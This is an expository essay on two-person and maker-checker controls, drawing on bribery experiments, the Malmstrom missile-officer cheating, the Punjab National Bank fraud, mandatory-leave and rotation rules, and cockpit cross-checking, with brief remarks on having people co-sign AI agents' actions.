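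### Two officials against one

Economists have used bribery games, played by volunteers for money, to test whether two officials are harder to bribe than one. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, ran such a game with 192 participants in Munich. In each of ten rounds, a player acting as a firm could send an official up to 12 units of money, and the experimenter tripled the amount. An official who accepted could do the firm a favour, which cost the official 4 units, earned the firm 16 and cost the public 24. The public's losses reduced either other participants' earnings or a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

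Some firms faced one official and others faced two, who had to agree. The two officials first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could chat online for a minute. The firm got no favour if they failed to agree after that, so either official could veto the favour.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official. With two, they succeeded 47% of the time if each official received the full bribe and 42% if they split it. If the two had decided independently, and each had been as willing as a lone official, about 6% of deals would have succeeded (0.25 × 0.25).

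The veto did little because officials who held it gave way. When the pair first disagreed about doing the favour, the deal still went through in 73% of cases with full bribes and 53% with split ones. Schikora found that only about 12% of statements in the chat messages mentioned the harm to others, and an argument about profit followed more than three-quarters of these.

Unlike in most workplaces, an official in the game who had accepted the bribe could refuse the favour and keep the money, so some deals failed because officials cheated the firm, not because they honestly refused. Pairs were better than individuals at keeping a corrupt bargain going so that the firm would pay again. This is a danger when the same two people deal with the same supplier for years, but it does not show that two officials are more easily tempted than one by a single bribe. The officials also had no way to report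 each other.

Results from other experiments are mixed on whether a second person helps. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) compares Schikora's game with two others. Frank and colleagues had groups of three in China and Germany make the decisions, and found no reduction in corruption. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch required two people to agree before paying a bribe, which reduced bribes when the game was repeated but not in a single round. Their second person was on the briber's side, so the result is only weak evidence about adding a second official.

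Horten noticed that adding a second person had failed to help in the two experiments where players could talk to each other, but had helped in the one where they couldn't. She tested whether communication explained the difference in an experiment with 177 people at the University of Passau. A firm could offer two officials a bribe, which succeeded only if both accepted. Each official accepted about as often with half a minute of chat (52%) as without it (50%), but both accepted 41% of bribes with chat and 25% without.

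Without the chat, the officials behaved almost exactly like two independent checkers. When they could chat and one accepted, the other also accepted 79% of the time. By the formulas in Swain and Guttmann's handbook, this is a dependence (d) of about 0.57, slightly above the handbook's "high" level. Talking seems to have made the officials agree more often without making either more corrupt.

Horten's study is a student seminar paper and needs repeating with more people. Players received snacks instead of money, and the harm to society was the experimenter tearing up a blank sheet of paper. Each player also made several decisions, which makes the statistical test look stronger than it is. The study is still a good reason to have co-signers record their decisions before discussing them. Colleagues who want to collude can talk elsewhere, but an honest signer would at least have taken a position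 before hearing the other's argument.

### Lying for a partner

A co-signer may also approve a false report that somebody else has started. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had one player roll a die in private and report the number to a partner, who then privately rolled a die and reported the result. If the two reported numbers matched, each player received that many euros; otherwise, neither received anything.

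Honest pairs would match in 16.7% of rounds. The 20 pairs in the main condition reported a match in 81.5% of rounds, and people who played both parts alone reported one in 55%. Half the second players reported a match in all 20 rounds. All five second players whose partner always claimed a six did this, compared with five of the other 15, which suggests that an obvious lie from the first player encouraged the second to lie too.

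The second player's position is similar to a checker's, because a lie by the first player pays only if the second player's report matches it. When Weisel and Shalvi gave the second player a fixed €1 per round regardless of the reports, matches fell to about 42%. Removing the second player's share of the profit greatly reduced lying, but many second players still lied when only their partner could gain. Two managers who approve an AI agent's orders would be in a similar position to the original pairs if both earned a bonus for every completed order, even if nobody bribed them.

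Weisel and Shalvi found similar results when they repeated the experiment in Britain. Wouda and colleagues later repeated the main condition and found a similar but smaller effect, according to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*.

*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined results from 123 experimental conditions, with 10,923 participants in total. On a scale where 0% is honesty and 100% is the most profitable lie every time, groups averaged about 36%. The simple model predicts a much higher figure, because none of the experiments punished lying. People were more likely to lie when their partner did, and they lied more in later rounds.

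Unlike Weisel and Shalvi, Leib and colleagues found no significant difference between groups whose members all earned the same from a lie and groups whose members did not. The results may be compatible, because the unequal groups mixed people who gained nothing from lying with people who still gained, but a different amount. The largest drop in lying in Weisel and Shalvi's experiment came from removing the gain altogether. A fixed salary for checkers is therefore still a sensible precaution, but paying the two people different bonuses may do nothing.

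Across all the tasks combined, groups lied less when lying harmed outsiders. This harm made no significant difference in the tasks where one person reported first and another followed, which most resemble maker-checker. Groups also lied much less outside the laboratory, averaging about 13% on the same scale, compared with 47% in the laboratory. Laboratory figures are therefore useful for comparing designs but a poor guide to how often real co-signers collude.

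Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a monitor whose role was to expose bribery. In *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, a study of 2,506 people in nine countries, they found substantially less bribery when a monitor was present. They attribute the drop to participants' belief that the monitor would expose corruption. This is consistent with Schikora's result, because the second official in that experiment shared in the bribe and could not report anyone. It suggests that an organisation worried about collusion should want someone outside the pair who can report both members.

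### Shared answers at Malmstrom

Loyalty can keep people quiet without a bribe. In early 2014 the US Air Force revealed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. Burns (2014) reported in *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* that the tests covered how to handle messages about targeting and launching missiles.

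The inquiry eventually implicated 100 officers and cleared nine, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). Four junior officers, whom investigators called "the librarians", were at the centre of the cheating. Messages on officers' phones suggested that it ran from November 2011 to November 2013. The commander's investigation reviewed 88 cases and substantiated 79. These included officers who had sent, received or asked for answers, and others who had only known about the cheating and said nothing.

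The pass mark was 90%, and General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the nuclear forces, said none of the officers had needed the answers to pass. They wanted 100% because commanders sometimes chose whom to promote by test scores alone. An officer who reported the cheating would have damaged colleagues' careers over a test they could have passed honestly.

The cheating came to light through an investigation into illegal drugs, not through a report to a superior. Investigators searched the phones of three Malmstrom officers and found test material on them. Nine commanders lost their posts and the base's senior officer resigned, although none of them had taken part. Wilson said investigators had found no cheating at the other two missile bases, but they had questioned leaders and focus groups there, which might not uncover cheating that people had agreed to hide.

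The cheating is relevant to the two-person rule because the Air Force drew its launch crews from these officers, and the rule relies on each officer to report a partner's wrongdoing. The Air Force's reliability programme also required colleagues to report concerns about each other, but for two years this did not expose the cheating. However, keeping quiet about a friend's test score is very different from helping a friend misuse a warhead. Sharing test answers did not break the two-person rule, and the Air Force said the cheating never endangered the weapons.

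The danger grows quickly as a norm of silence spreads. If one officer in ten would cover for a partner, there is about a 1% chance that both officers in a randomly paired crew would. If half would, the chance is 25%, and it is higher if friends serve together.

Some crews had also broken rules on duty. In October 2013 the Associated Press reported that the Air Force had punished two launch crews that year, one at Malmstrom and one at Minot, for leaving the blast door of their underground control centre open while one officer slept. The door must be shut when an officer is asleep, to keep intruders from reaching the launch codes. Unnamed officials told the agency that crews had done this many more times without being caught. These violations are more direct evidence that partners tolerated each other's shortcuts than the test cheating is, though they are far less serious than an unauthorised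 launch.

### Why colleagues stop checking

Tirole's inequality can describe loyalty if it includes a term, L, for the personal harm a checker suffers by reporting a colleague, such as a lost friendship or a reputation for disloyalty. The checker then reports only if R > kB + L. At Malmstrom there was apparently no bribe, so B was zero, but L was large and the reward for reporting, R, was small or nonexistent.

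Even routine checking can hurt a checker's standing with the person being checked. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave participants a task in which they could exaggerate their performance for money, and assigned each a leader who could check the report. Participants rated leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent, and trusted them with more money in a later game. In a second experiment, leaders gained this benefit when both people profited from the cheating, but not when the participant cheated at the leader's expense. A checker who wants to be liked therefore has a reason to check less, even if nobody asks them to.

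Engdahl (2014), in *Ensuring regulatory compliance in banking and finance through effective controls*, found similar problems in cases from Swedish finance. Checkers neglected to review their colleagues' work because they were gullible, loyal or dependent on them. This neglect did not stop the checkers from carrying on with their own jobs. Engdahl argues that dividing a task between two people works only under certain social conditions:

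- The two need relative autonomy, so that the checker can refuse without relying on the colleague's goodwill.
- Both need to depend on a third party, such as a manager or client outside the pair.
- Their tasks need to depend on each other, so that one person's failure to do the work properly causes a problem for the other.

The last condition is probably the most useful to a designer, because it doesn't rely on the checker's courage. In Anderson's example of corporate purchasing, an accounts clerk cannot match an invoice without a delivery record, so a store clerk's neglect soon becomes visible. An approver who only has to click a button can neglect the review for years without making anyone's job harder. Engdahl's evidence comes from cases where the control failed, so it cannot show how often loyal colleagues check each other properly.

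### Punjab National Bank

In February 2018, Punjab National Bank disclosed a fraud of about $1.8 billion at a Mumbai branch. Indian investigators accused a deputy manager, Gokulnath Shetty, and a junior colleague, Manoj Kharat, of issuing unauthorised letters of undertaking for companies linked to two jewellers, Nirav Modi and his uncle Mehul Choksi. The letters committed the bank to repaying loans from other banks. They were similar to the letters of guarantee for which Anderson recommends two signatures. Modi and Choksi have denied wrongdoing.

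According to the investigators, the staff sent the letters over Swift but left them out of the bank's main accounting system, which was not linked to Swift at the time. The lending banks received properly authenticated promises, while Punjab National's own accounts showed no debt from them. Nobody in accounting was waiting for a record of the letters, so leaving them out did not hold up anyone else's work. Engdahl's condition about interdependent tasks would close this kind of gap.

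Investigators also said that another manager at the branch had accepted gold coins and jewellery from Modi. If so, the case fits Tirole's model better than Malmstrom does, because somebody outside the bank stood to gain enormous sums and could easily outbid any reward for honesty. No outsider was bribing the officers at Malmstrom, so making bribery more expensive would not have changed their behaviour. Commanders could have reduced the pressure to cheat by accepting test scores of 90%. At the bank, linking the two computer systems would have made the letters much harder to hide, whatever the staff's motives.

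The fraud came to light after Shetty retired in 2017. In January 2018 Modi's companies asked the branch for new letters, and the staff now handling such requests demanded full cash security. The companies replied that they had never needed it before. The staff searched the bank's accounts and found no record of the earlier letters.

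## Job rotation, random pairing and mandatory leave

The Punjab National Bank fraud surfaced because new staff happened to take over the work, but organisations can also bring in a newcomer deliberately. Job rotation moves people to new duties or partners after a set period, which gives co-signers less time to build trust. Random pairing chooses co-signers by lot, so nobody planning a fraud knows who will approve it. Mandatory leave keeps an employee away while a colleague does the job, which exposes a fraud that needs daily attention to stay hidden.

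Rotation also reduces the bribe each approver can demand. Suppose a fraud earns a clerk $20,000 a year. An approver who will stay for five years can demand up to $100,000 to keep quiet. If approvers rotate every year, each can demand at most $20,000, and the clerk has to bribe a new one each year. If half of all approvers would take the money, the chance that five in a row would is about 3%.

### Two weeks away from the books

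The California Department of Business Oversight's *Two-Week Absence Policy* (1985), a letter answering an enquiry, explains why bank supervisors want employees to take leave. A large embezzlement usually requires the embezzler to be constantly present to alter records and answer customers' questions. No state law required two weeks' leave, but the department considered it part of safe and sound banking.

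The Federal Reserve issued its *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) after what it called significant trading losses caused by illegal activities. It also expects banks to keep employees in sensitive positions, such as trading and wire transfers, away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. Another employee must process the absent person's daily work, which the Federal Reserve considers the most important part of the requirement. The bank must also cut off the absent person's remote access and stop colleagues from carrying out their instructions. The guidance is still current, and a revision in October 2025 removed references to reputational risk but kept the two-week minimum.

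The FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, goes further in the 2004 edition of its examination manual. It recommends two uninterrupted weeks of leave for all officers and employees, and job rotation that management plans but does not announce to staff. Banks have some room to depart from this. Examiners should encourage the board of a bank that does so to review its policy and exceptions every year, according to the manual as quoted in BankersOnline's *Bankers' Time Off*.

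The weeks need to be consecutive because an embezzler can often prepare records a few days ahead or ask a customer to wait until Monday. Even two weeks may be too short. If the embezzler must act once a month to keep the fraud hidden, a two-week absence at a random time has about a 47% chance of covering that day (14 ÷ 30). If they must act once a quarter, the chance is about 15%. An employee who chooses the dates can avoid being away on that day.

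India has dealt with that last problem. The Reserve Bank of India's *Mandatory Leave for Employees Posted in Sensitive Positions or Areas of Operation* (2021) requires banks to put such employees on leave for at least ten working days in a row each year, without warning. It replaced a 2015 circular in which the Reserve Bank complained that banks were not implementing mandatory leave effectively, and asked for surprise only in the most sensitive posts. The 2021 rule also bars employees on leave from every work system except corporate email. That exception is a weakness because an absent employee can email instructions to a colleague, which the Federal Reserve's guidance is meant to prevent.

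### Bribing a stranger

In 1998 the German government ordered regular rotation of staff in posts vulnerable to corruption. Abbink tested the idea with a bribery game at the University of Bonn in *Staff Rotation* (1999), later published in a journal as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004). In each of 30 rounds, a player acting as a firm could offer an official up to nine talers, the game's currency, and the experimenter tripled any bribe the official accepted. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid both players 36 talers, and a manipulated one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but took three talers from each of the other 16 players. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose everything they had earned.

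Abbink compared 18 pairs who had stayed together in an earlier experiment with 54 people who played in new random pairs every round. With random pairing, the average bribe offered fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the share of manipulated decisions fell from 43% to 14%. Manipulated decisions fell partly because there were fewer offers and partly because officials who were offered a bribe returned the favour less often.

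Abbink divided each session of the Bonn experiment into groups of three firms and three officials without telling anyone, so a firm faced the same official about one round in three, more often than the players realised. But the firm could not recognise that official or reward past favours. Real co-signers know each other's names, so rotation within a small office would probably achieve less than it did in the experiment.

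Later experiments mostly support the result. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but reduced how often officials accepted them and made bad decisions in return. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries who had taken a bribe from a stranger were more likely to keep it and do nothing in return. German firms anticipated this and offered less.

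In all these games the briber is an outsider. Two co-signers who approve each other's false claims rely on the same kind of trust, so rotation should weaken their bargain too. It would be less effective against loyalty to a whole group, because a new partner may belong to the same group.

### Reporting before a successor arrives

A loan officer who has managed a borrower for years has a reason to hide signs that the loan is going bad. *Information and incentives inside the firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010) studied a multinational bank in Argentina whose officers rated each firm's risk every month and recommended how much to lend it. The bank's policy was to give each firm a new officer after three years.

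According to a 2008 draft of the paper, ratings became more optimistic and less accurate over the first two years, then recovered in the third. After allowing for other banks' ratings, firms rated 2 on a five-point scale were no more likely to default than firms rated 1 at the end of the second year, but 28 percentage points more likely at the end of the third. Computer-generated ratings based on the firms' accounts and payment history showed no such pattern, so the firms had probably not changed.

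Officers had good reason to report bad news before a successor did. Those who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer firms, but the career damage was two to four times as large for officers whose successors exposed the problem. Successors suffered no such damage for bad news they reported in their first six months. Reporting improved even where the expected handover did not happen, which suggests that the prospect of a handover was enough to improve it.

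The threat works only if the successor can tell what the previous person did. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) studied crop loans at an Indian state-owned bank that also moved its officers after about three years. The farmers had no accounts or tax records, and they repaid everything at the end of 12 months. So a loan made late in one officer's posting came due under the next, and the bank could not tell which of the two had been careless.

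Loans that officers made in the last six months of their expected posting were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones, and loans made in the last month were 22% more likely to default. Loans that should have passed to a successor but stayed with the same officer also did worse. Bhowal and colleagues take this as evidence that officers had put less effort into choosing those borrowers. But officers nearing the end of their posting were less likely to lend to people who had defaulted before, because a successor could look up those defaults.

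Moving officers unexpectedly may also help. Among loans that changed hands, those from officers who had moved early defaulted less than those from officers who left on schedule. Bhowal and colleagues call this only suggestive, because they did not know why the early moves happened. The two banks' experience is a good reason to store the evidence behind each co-signer's approval, such as the invoice and the contract, where the next person can examine it.

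### What fraud investigators report

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about frauds they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. About 27% of the victim organisations had job rotation or mandatory leave. Their median loss was $65,000, compared with $128,000 at organisations with neither, and the typical fraud lasted eight months instead of 12.

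There is a strong reason not to attribute these correlations to rotation or leave. All 18 controls in the survey were associated with lower losses, including employee support programmes, with which the median loss was 36% lower. Counselling services are unlikely to prevent that much theft. Organisations that adopt one control probably adopt others and are better run. Organisation size explains little of the difference, since the median loss was $126,000 at organisations with fewer than 100 employees and between $100,000 and $123,000 at larger ones.

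The survey also includes only discovered frauds, so it can't show how many frauds rotation prevented or how many remain hidden. Refusing to take holidays is one of its warning signs. ACFE reports a median loss of $250,000 in cases with this sign, against $104,000 for all cases. This fits the supervisors' reasoning about constant presence, but the survey covers only people who committed fraud, so it doesn't show how many honest employees also skip their holidays.

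### Choosing partners by lot

Suppose n people are qualified to co-sign and k of them would collude. If the organisation draws two at random, the chance that both would collude is

k(k − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The first and third rows of the table use figures from Malmstrom only to illustrate the scale. The figures are the four "librarians" and the 91 officers whom the inquiry implicated and did not clear, in a pool of about 190. The last column applies to maker-checker, where a colluding maker has already entered a transaction and the system picks the checker at random.

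| People in the pool | Would collude | Random pair who would both collude | Colluding maker draws a colluding checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 4 | 0.03% (1 in 3,000) | 1.6% (1 in 63) |
| 190 | 19 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 190 | 91 | 23% | 48% |
| 10 | 4 | 13% | 33% |

Random pairing is very effective against a small ring in a large pool. If the ring's four members could choose their own partners, they could always work together. Random pairing fails against a norm that half the pool shares. Adding a third random signer would only reduce the chance that every signer shares the norm from 23% to 11%. Commanders facing that problem would need to change what people gain from staying silent, or bring in co-signers from another unit.

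The last column is more useful for payments, because a dishonest clerk decides when to enter a false invoice. One chance in 63 of drawing an accomplice is still a good deterrent if a refusal leads to an investigation, but a poor one if the clerk can cancel the entry and try again. The system should therefore keep the same checker for a re-entered payment and report repeated cancellations. Somebody outside the pool should also control the draw, since a clerk who controlled it could choose their own checker.

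All these figures assume that an honest partner always refuses, but Schikora's experiment gives good reason to doubt this. If colluders persuaded honest partners half the time, the ring of four would succeed in about 2% of random pairs instead of 0.03%, and the group of 91 in 48% instead of 23%.

### Familiarity or independence

Rotation and random pairing can reduce performance, because people who know the work and each other often do better. In a NASA simulator study by Foushee and colleagues (1986), airline crews who had just finished several days of flying together were more tired than rested crews, yet made fewer serious errors. Their recent experience of working together seems to have outweighed the fatigue. Abbink points out that rotation also requires more training, and perhaps higher pay for staff who must be able to do several jobs.

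A stranger can be a better checker than a familiar colleague, even if the stranger misses more errors when working alone. In a made-up but plausible example using Swain and Guttmann's formulas, a familiar colleague who would miss 10% of errors alone misses about 23% when dependence is moderate. A stranger with low dependence could miss up to about 19% alone and still do no worse overall.

The balance depends on how closely the two people have to work together. Pilots must coordinate from minute to minute, so splitting up a good crew can be dangerous. Two people who separately review a payment or an AI agent's proposed action hardly need to coordinate, so the case for pairing strangers is much stronger. An organisation can also keep some expertise by moving only one member of a pair at a time, or by pairing only people trained on the same procedure.

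These controls are hardest for small teams. In ACFE's cases, only 8% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees had rotation or mandatory leave, compared with 32% of larger ones. The Federal Reserve lets small banks consider continuous rotation of assignments instead of required absences, but rotation also needs a second person who can do the job. If a firm has only one bookkeeper, the work may wait until the bookkeeper returns, in which case the absence reveals very little.

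An outside inspector can partly replace the missing colleague. *Banking and Bookkeeping* describes bank inspectors who arrive at a branch without notice and insist that staff balance all the books before going home. In ACFE's survey, the median loss was $74,000 where organisations used surprise audits and $149,000 where they did not, a correlation with the same limits as the one for rotation. Surprise audits require no spare staff, but only 16% of the small organisations used them.

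## Deference to the senior person: lessons from airline cockpits

Choosing a co-signer at random makes collusion harder, but the person chosen may still be junior to the person they have to check. Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades. An airliner's captain has the final say, and the first officer, or co-pilot, is supposed to point out the captain's mistakes.

### Flying and monitoring

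On each flight, one pilot works the controls and the other monitors. The monitoring pilot reads out checklists, watches the instruments and calls out any deviation from the planned height, speed or course. They can also take control if necessary. Captains and first officers usually swap these roles from one flight to the next, so the junior pilot checks the senior one on about half of all flights.

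Under this arrangement, called cross-checking, the flight continues unless somebody objects, whereas a payment under maker-checker waits until somebody approves it. A first officer with a doubt therefore has to interrupt, often within seconds, and may turn out to be wrong. A co-signature rule for AI-initiated actions would be safer in this respect, as long as the action waits when nobody answers.

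### What the KLM crew said at Tenerife

An authority gradient is the difference in status between two people that makes the junior slow to challenge the senior. The best-known example is the collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife in the Canary Islands on 27 March 1977, which killed 583 people. A KLM captain had started his take-off in fog while a Pan Am aircraft was still taxiing along the same runway.

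Both of the captain's juniors had spoken up, according to the cockpit transcript in *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA. The co-pilot said they had no clearance from air traffic control, and the captain replied that he knew and told him to ask for it. The controller then gave them a route to fly after take-off, but not permission to take off. The captain released the brakes while the co-pilot was still reading the route back. This time the co-pilot did not object. He ended his message by saying that they were now "at take-off", which the controller took to mean that the aircraft was in position and waiting.

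About 20 seconds later the flight engineer heard Pan Am promise to report when it had left the runway. He asked whether Pan Am was not clear. The captain missed the question and asked him to repeat it, then answered with an emphatic "Oh, yes". Neither of the other crew members said anything more, and the aircraft collided about 13 seconds later.

Spain's *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978) lists the captain's emphatic answer as part of the fundamental cause. The investigators thought his "great prestige" had perhaps made it hard for the other two crew members to imagine him making such a mistake. Everyone on the KLM aircraft died, so the investigators couldn't ask them. The captain was also under pressure because he was close to a legal limit on working hours, and two overlapping radio messages had produced a whistle that partly obscured the controller's instruction to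 wait.

The flight engineer had noticed the most important fact, that Pan Am was still on the runway, but he raised it as a question, and the captain's confident answer settled it. If he had said so directly and told the captain to stop, the captain would have had more reason to check.

### Thirty-seven accidents

In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), the US National Transportation Safety Board looked for similar failures in 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which investigators had found the crew at least partly responsible. Of the 302 errors the board identified, 70 were failures to monitor or challenge someone else's error. Such failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 19 accidents, one followed the last of the errors that caused the crash, often when the crew still had a final chance to prevent it.

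Crews were much more likely to let some kinds of error pass than others. The table gives the NTSB's counts for the four most common kinds and the percentages calculated from them. The true percentages may be higher, because investigators sometimes lacked the evidence to record a failure to challenge.

| Original error | Number | Recorded as unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying to the wrong height or position | 19 | 13 | 68% |
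| Poor decision, such as continuing a bad approach | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Poor handling of the aircraft | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Procedural slip, such as a skipped checklist | 73 | 11 | 15% |

It is harder for a first officer to challenge a decision than to point out a skipped checklist, where the first officer is plainly right, because challenging a decision means questioning the captain's judgement. It is also hard to know when to speak. In 20 of the 28 unchallenged decisions, the mistake was a failure to act, such as not abandoning an approach, and a first officer can always hope that the captain is about to act.

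Inexperience may have made speaking up harder. More than half of the first officers were in their first year in the job. Of the 15 accidents with available records, 11 happened on the crew's first day together, far more than the NTSB would have expected from airline schedules.

The NTSB could not tell whether the silent crew members had missed the errors or had noticed them and kept quiet. Encouraging people to speak up would help only if they had noticed. A study of accidents also leaves out the flights on which a challenge prevented an accident.

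### Sixty ordinary flights

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports a study of routine flights. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the spare cockpit seat on 60 flights at three airlines and noted every deviation from written procedure, however small. He recorded 899, or about 15 per flight. Somebody corrected only 18% of them.

Many of the deviations were in the checks themselves. Pilots left out 113 required verifications, and somebody corrected only one of these omissions. In 43 cases a pilot answered a checklist item before looking or without looking at all, or confirmed a setting that was wrong. On 17 occasions the monitoring pilot recited a checklist from memory instead of reading it.

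Pilots are also supposed to call out when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from levelling off. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews missed this call about a third of the time, often because they waited for an automatic chime at the same height. The chime is highly reliable, but it may not sound if someone has set the automation wrongly, which is when the crew most needs the call.

The crews performed better than these figures suggest. Pilots probably deviated in well under 1% of the cases where they could have, and in a sample of 31 flights, 89% of the deviations had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. An earlier study of airline flights found that crews caught 36% of errors, and a simulator study found 63%, probably in part because those observers ignored trivial slips. Each flight had only one observer, so nobody could check Berman's counts.

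As monitoring pilots, first officers corrected 12.1% of the deviations captains made while flying, and captains corrected 27.9% of those first officers made. This gap is the closest thing to a measurement of the authority gradient, although part of it may exist because captains notice more deviations.

The gap did not appear when the flying pilot was correcting the monitoring pilot. In that role, first officers corrected 8.5% of captains' deviations, and captains corrected 6.2% of first officers'. If first officers were simply afraid to correct captains, they should have done worse here too. Deference may matter mainly when the captain is flying the aircraft and deciding what to do with it.

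### Training, scripts and taking over

Crew resource management (CRM) is training in how a crew shares information, divides up work and makes decisions. It also teaches junior pilots to argue for the course of action they think is best, even if this causes conflict. The FAA's guidance calls for a classroom introduction, regular simulator practice with feedback, and reinforcement by instructors and managers. In 1994 the NTSB recommended that this training be compulsory for major US airlines, and the FAA later required it.

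The NTSB also wanted airlines to have pilots practice challenging each other's mistakes in the simulator. A pilot who flies well gives a colleague nothing to challenge, so the NTSB suggested that the flying pilot sometimes make a mistake on purpose. It acknowledged that pilots might carry bad habits into real flights, but thought the practice was worth the risk. This seems right, since a junior pilot who has never contradicted a captain is unlikely to do it well for the first time in an emergency.

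The evidence that CRM improves attitudes is stronger than the evidence that it reduces accidents. Research by NASA and the FAA found that attitudes improved after the initial course but tended to slip back without further training. Accident rates have fallen since CRM began, but aircraft and warning systems have also improved. The flights Berman studied took place after many airlines had adopted CRM, and first officers still corrected few of their captains' deviations. The study had no untrained crews for comparison, so it can't show how much the training helped.

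Required call-outs make it part of the first officer's job to challenge the captain. An approach must be stable, with the right speed, descent rate and settings for landing, by a fixed height, typically 1,000 or 500 feet. If it is not, the monitoring pilot must say so, and the flying pilot must climb away and try again. When the captain is flying, the first officer can make this call by reading the instruments, without having to judge the captain.

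But crews often ignored this rule. On Berman's flights, nine approaches were still unstable at the final height, and crews landed from eight of them. All eight became stable lower down, so the pilots may have seen that the problem was nearly solved. Dismukes and Berman warn that if an airline insists on strict rules while pressing hard for punctuality, pilots will conclude that the rules are only for show. They suggest calling out the size of the problem, such as "20 knots fast", which tells the flying pilot what to correct and may be easier for a first officer to say.

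Some airlines also have a two-challenge rule. If the flying pilot does not respond to two calls, the other pilot must assume something is wrong and take over. This clearly permits a first officer to act when a captain has fallen ill, but it would not have applied at Tenerife, because the captain did answer. A rule for that situation would have to depend on the danger itself, for example by requiring the crew to stop if anyone doubts the runway is clear.

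There is little evidence on how well takeovers work. In three of the NTSB's 37 accidents, the captain took the controls from the first officer, and in all three the crew made further errors that helped cause the accident. Three cases are too few to judge the practice, and none involved a junior pilot overruling a senior one. Most co-signers don't need the power to take over, since they can stop an act by refusing to sign.

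### Giving the junior pilot the controls

Another remedy is to have the first officer fly while the captain monitors, so that the person checking has the authority to object. The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents the NTSB studied. Captains often take the controls in bad weather and usually steer on the ground, so the NTSB set aside 22 accidents where such circumstances might have affected who was flying. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15.

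If captains fly half of all flights, the chance that a captain would be flying in at least 13 of 15 cases is about four in 1,000. But captains flew 37 of Berman's 60 flights, and at that rate the chance is about four in 100. The NTSB drew no conclusion from the pattern because first officers were flying in too few of the accidents to allow a comparison. It did cite a NASA simulator experiment in which captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were flying the aircraft.

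The correction rates in Berman's study also support having the first officer fly while the captain monitors. First officers failed to correct about 88% of a flying captain's deviations, while captains failed to correct 72% of a flying first officer's. A first officer could therefore make up to about 22% more deviations than a captain without leaving more uncorrected. Flying first officers made slightly fewer, 4.2 per flight against 4.6, though the difference was not statistically significant. These figures are only a rough guide because they count a missed call-out the same as a dangerous descent.

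In poor visibility, some airlines already use a version of this called a monitored approach. The first officer flies the approach while the captain watches, who then takes over to land once the runway is in sight. Other airlines have required captains to fly in bad weather, which puts the more experienced pilot at the controls but leaves the junior one to catch mistakes.

The office equivalent is for the junior person to decide first and the senior person to review. This works when a clerk proposes a payment, but not when the chief executive has already asked an AI agent to make it. In that case the co-signer should be someone whose career does not depend on the chief executive, which may mean someone outside the company.

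### A flight attendant in the cockpit

Three days after the Germanwings crash of March 2015, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two crew members in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot left, a flight attendant usually came in, which created a much more unequal pair. The attendant could open the door if the remaining pilot refused to, but had even less authority than a first officer to object.

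In 2017, after EASA had left the decision to airlines, Lufthansa (which owned Germanwings) and other German airlines dropped the rule. They argued that it had not made flights safer, and that it gave more people access to the cockpit and meant the door was opened more often. The lack of a visible benefit is weak evidence against the rule, because pilots so rarely crash airliners on purpose that even an effective rule would probably have had no visible effect in two years.

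### Flying with one pilot

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit for long periods. According to an EASA study, they argue that automation is already good enough for one pilot to manage much of the cruise while the other sleeps. EASA calls this extended minimum-crew operations. It also examined single-pilot operations, in which one pilot flies alone from take-off to landing.

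EASA required evidence that flights would be at least as safe as they are with two pilots. The research, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, included simulator experiments. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes tests of pilots' workload, awareness and decision-making in normal flight and when equipment failed.

In June 2025 EASA reported that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). EASA said it would need more research and new technology before it could recommend going ahead. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists pilot incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking as risks that current technology could not adequately reduce.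 FLYER reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, said the finding could not be clearer. Pilots and aircraft manufacturers both have a financial interest in the question.

The finding shows only that the people who wanted to remove the second pilot could not prove it was safe, not that flying with one pilot is more dangerous. EASA was right to put the burden of proof on them. The finding is also limited evidence about whether a machine can replace a human checker, because a second pilot is a backup as well as a check. Three of the four risks that AFM lists concern a lone pilot who falls ill or asleep, whereas payments can wait if their only approver falls asleep.

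The US drug regulator reached a different conclusion when it let machines replace one of two workers in making medicines. Those machines follow a written recipe, and a person can check the batch before anyone takes the drug. A pilot must handle whatever happens during the flight, and a check after landing would come too late.

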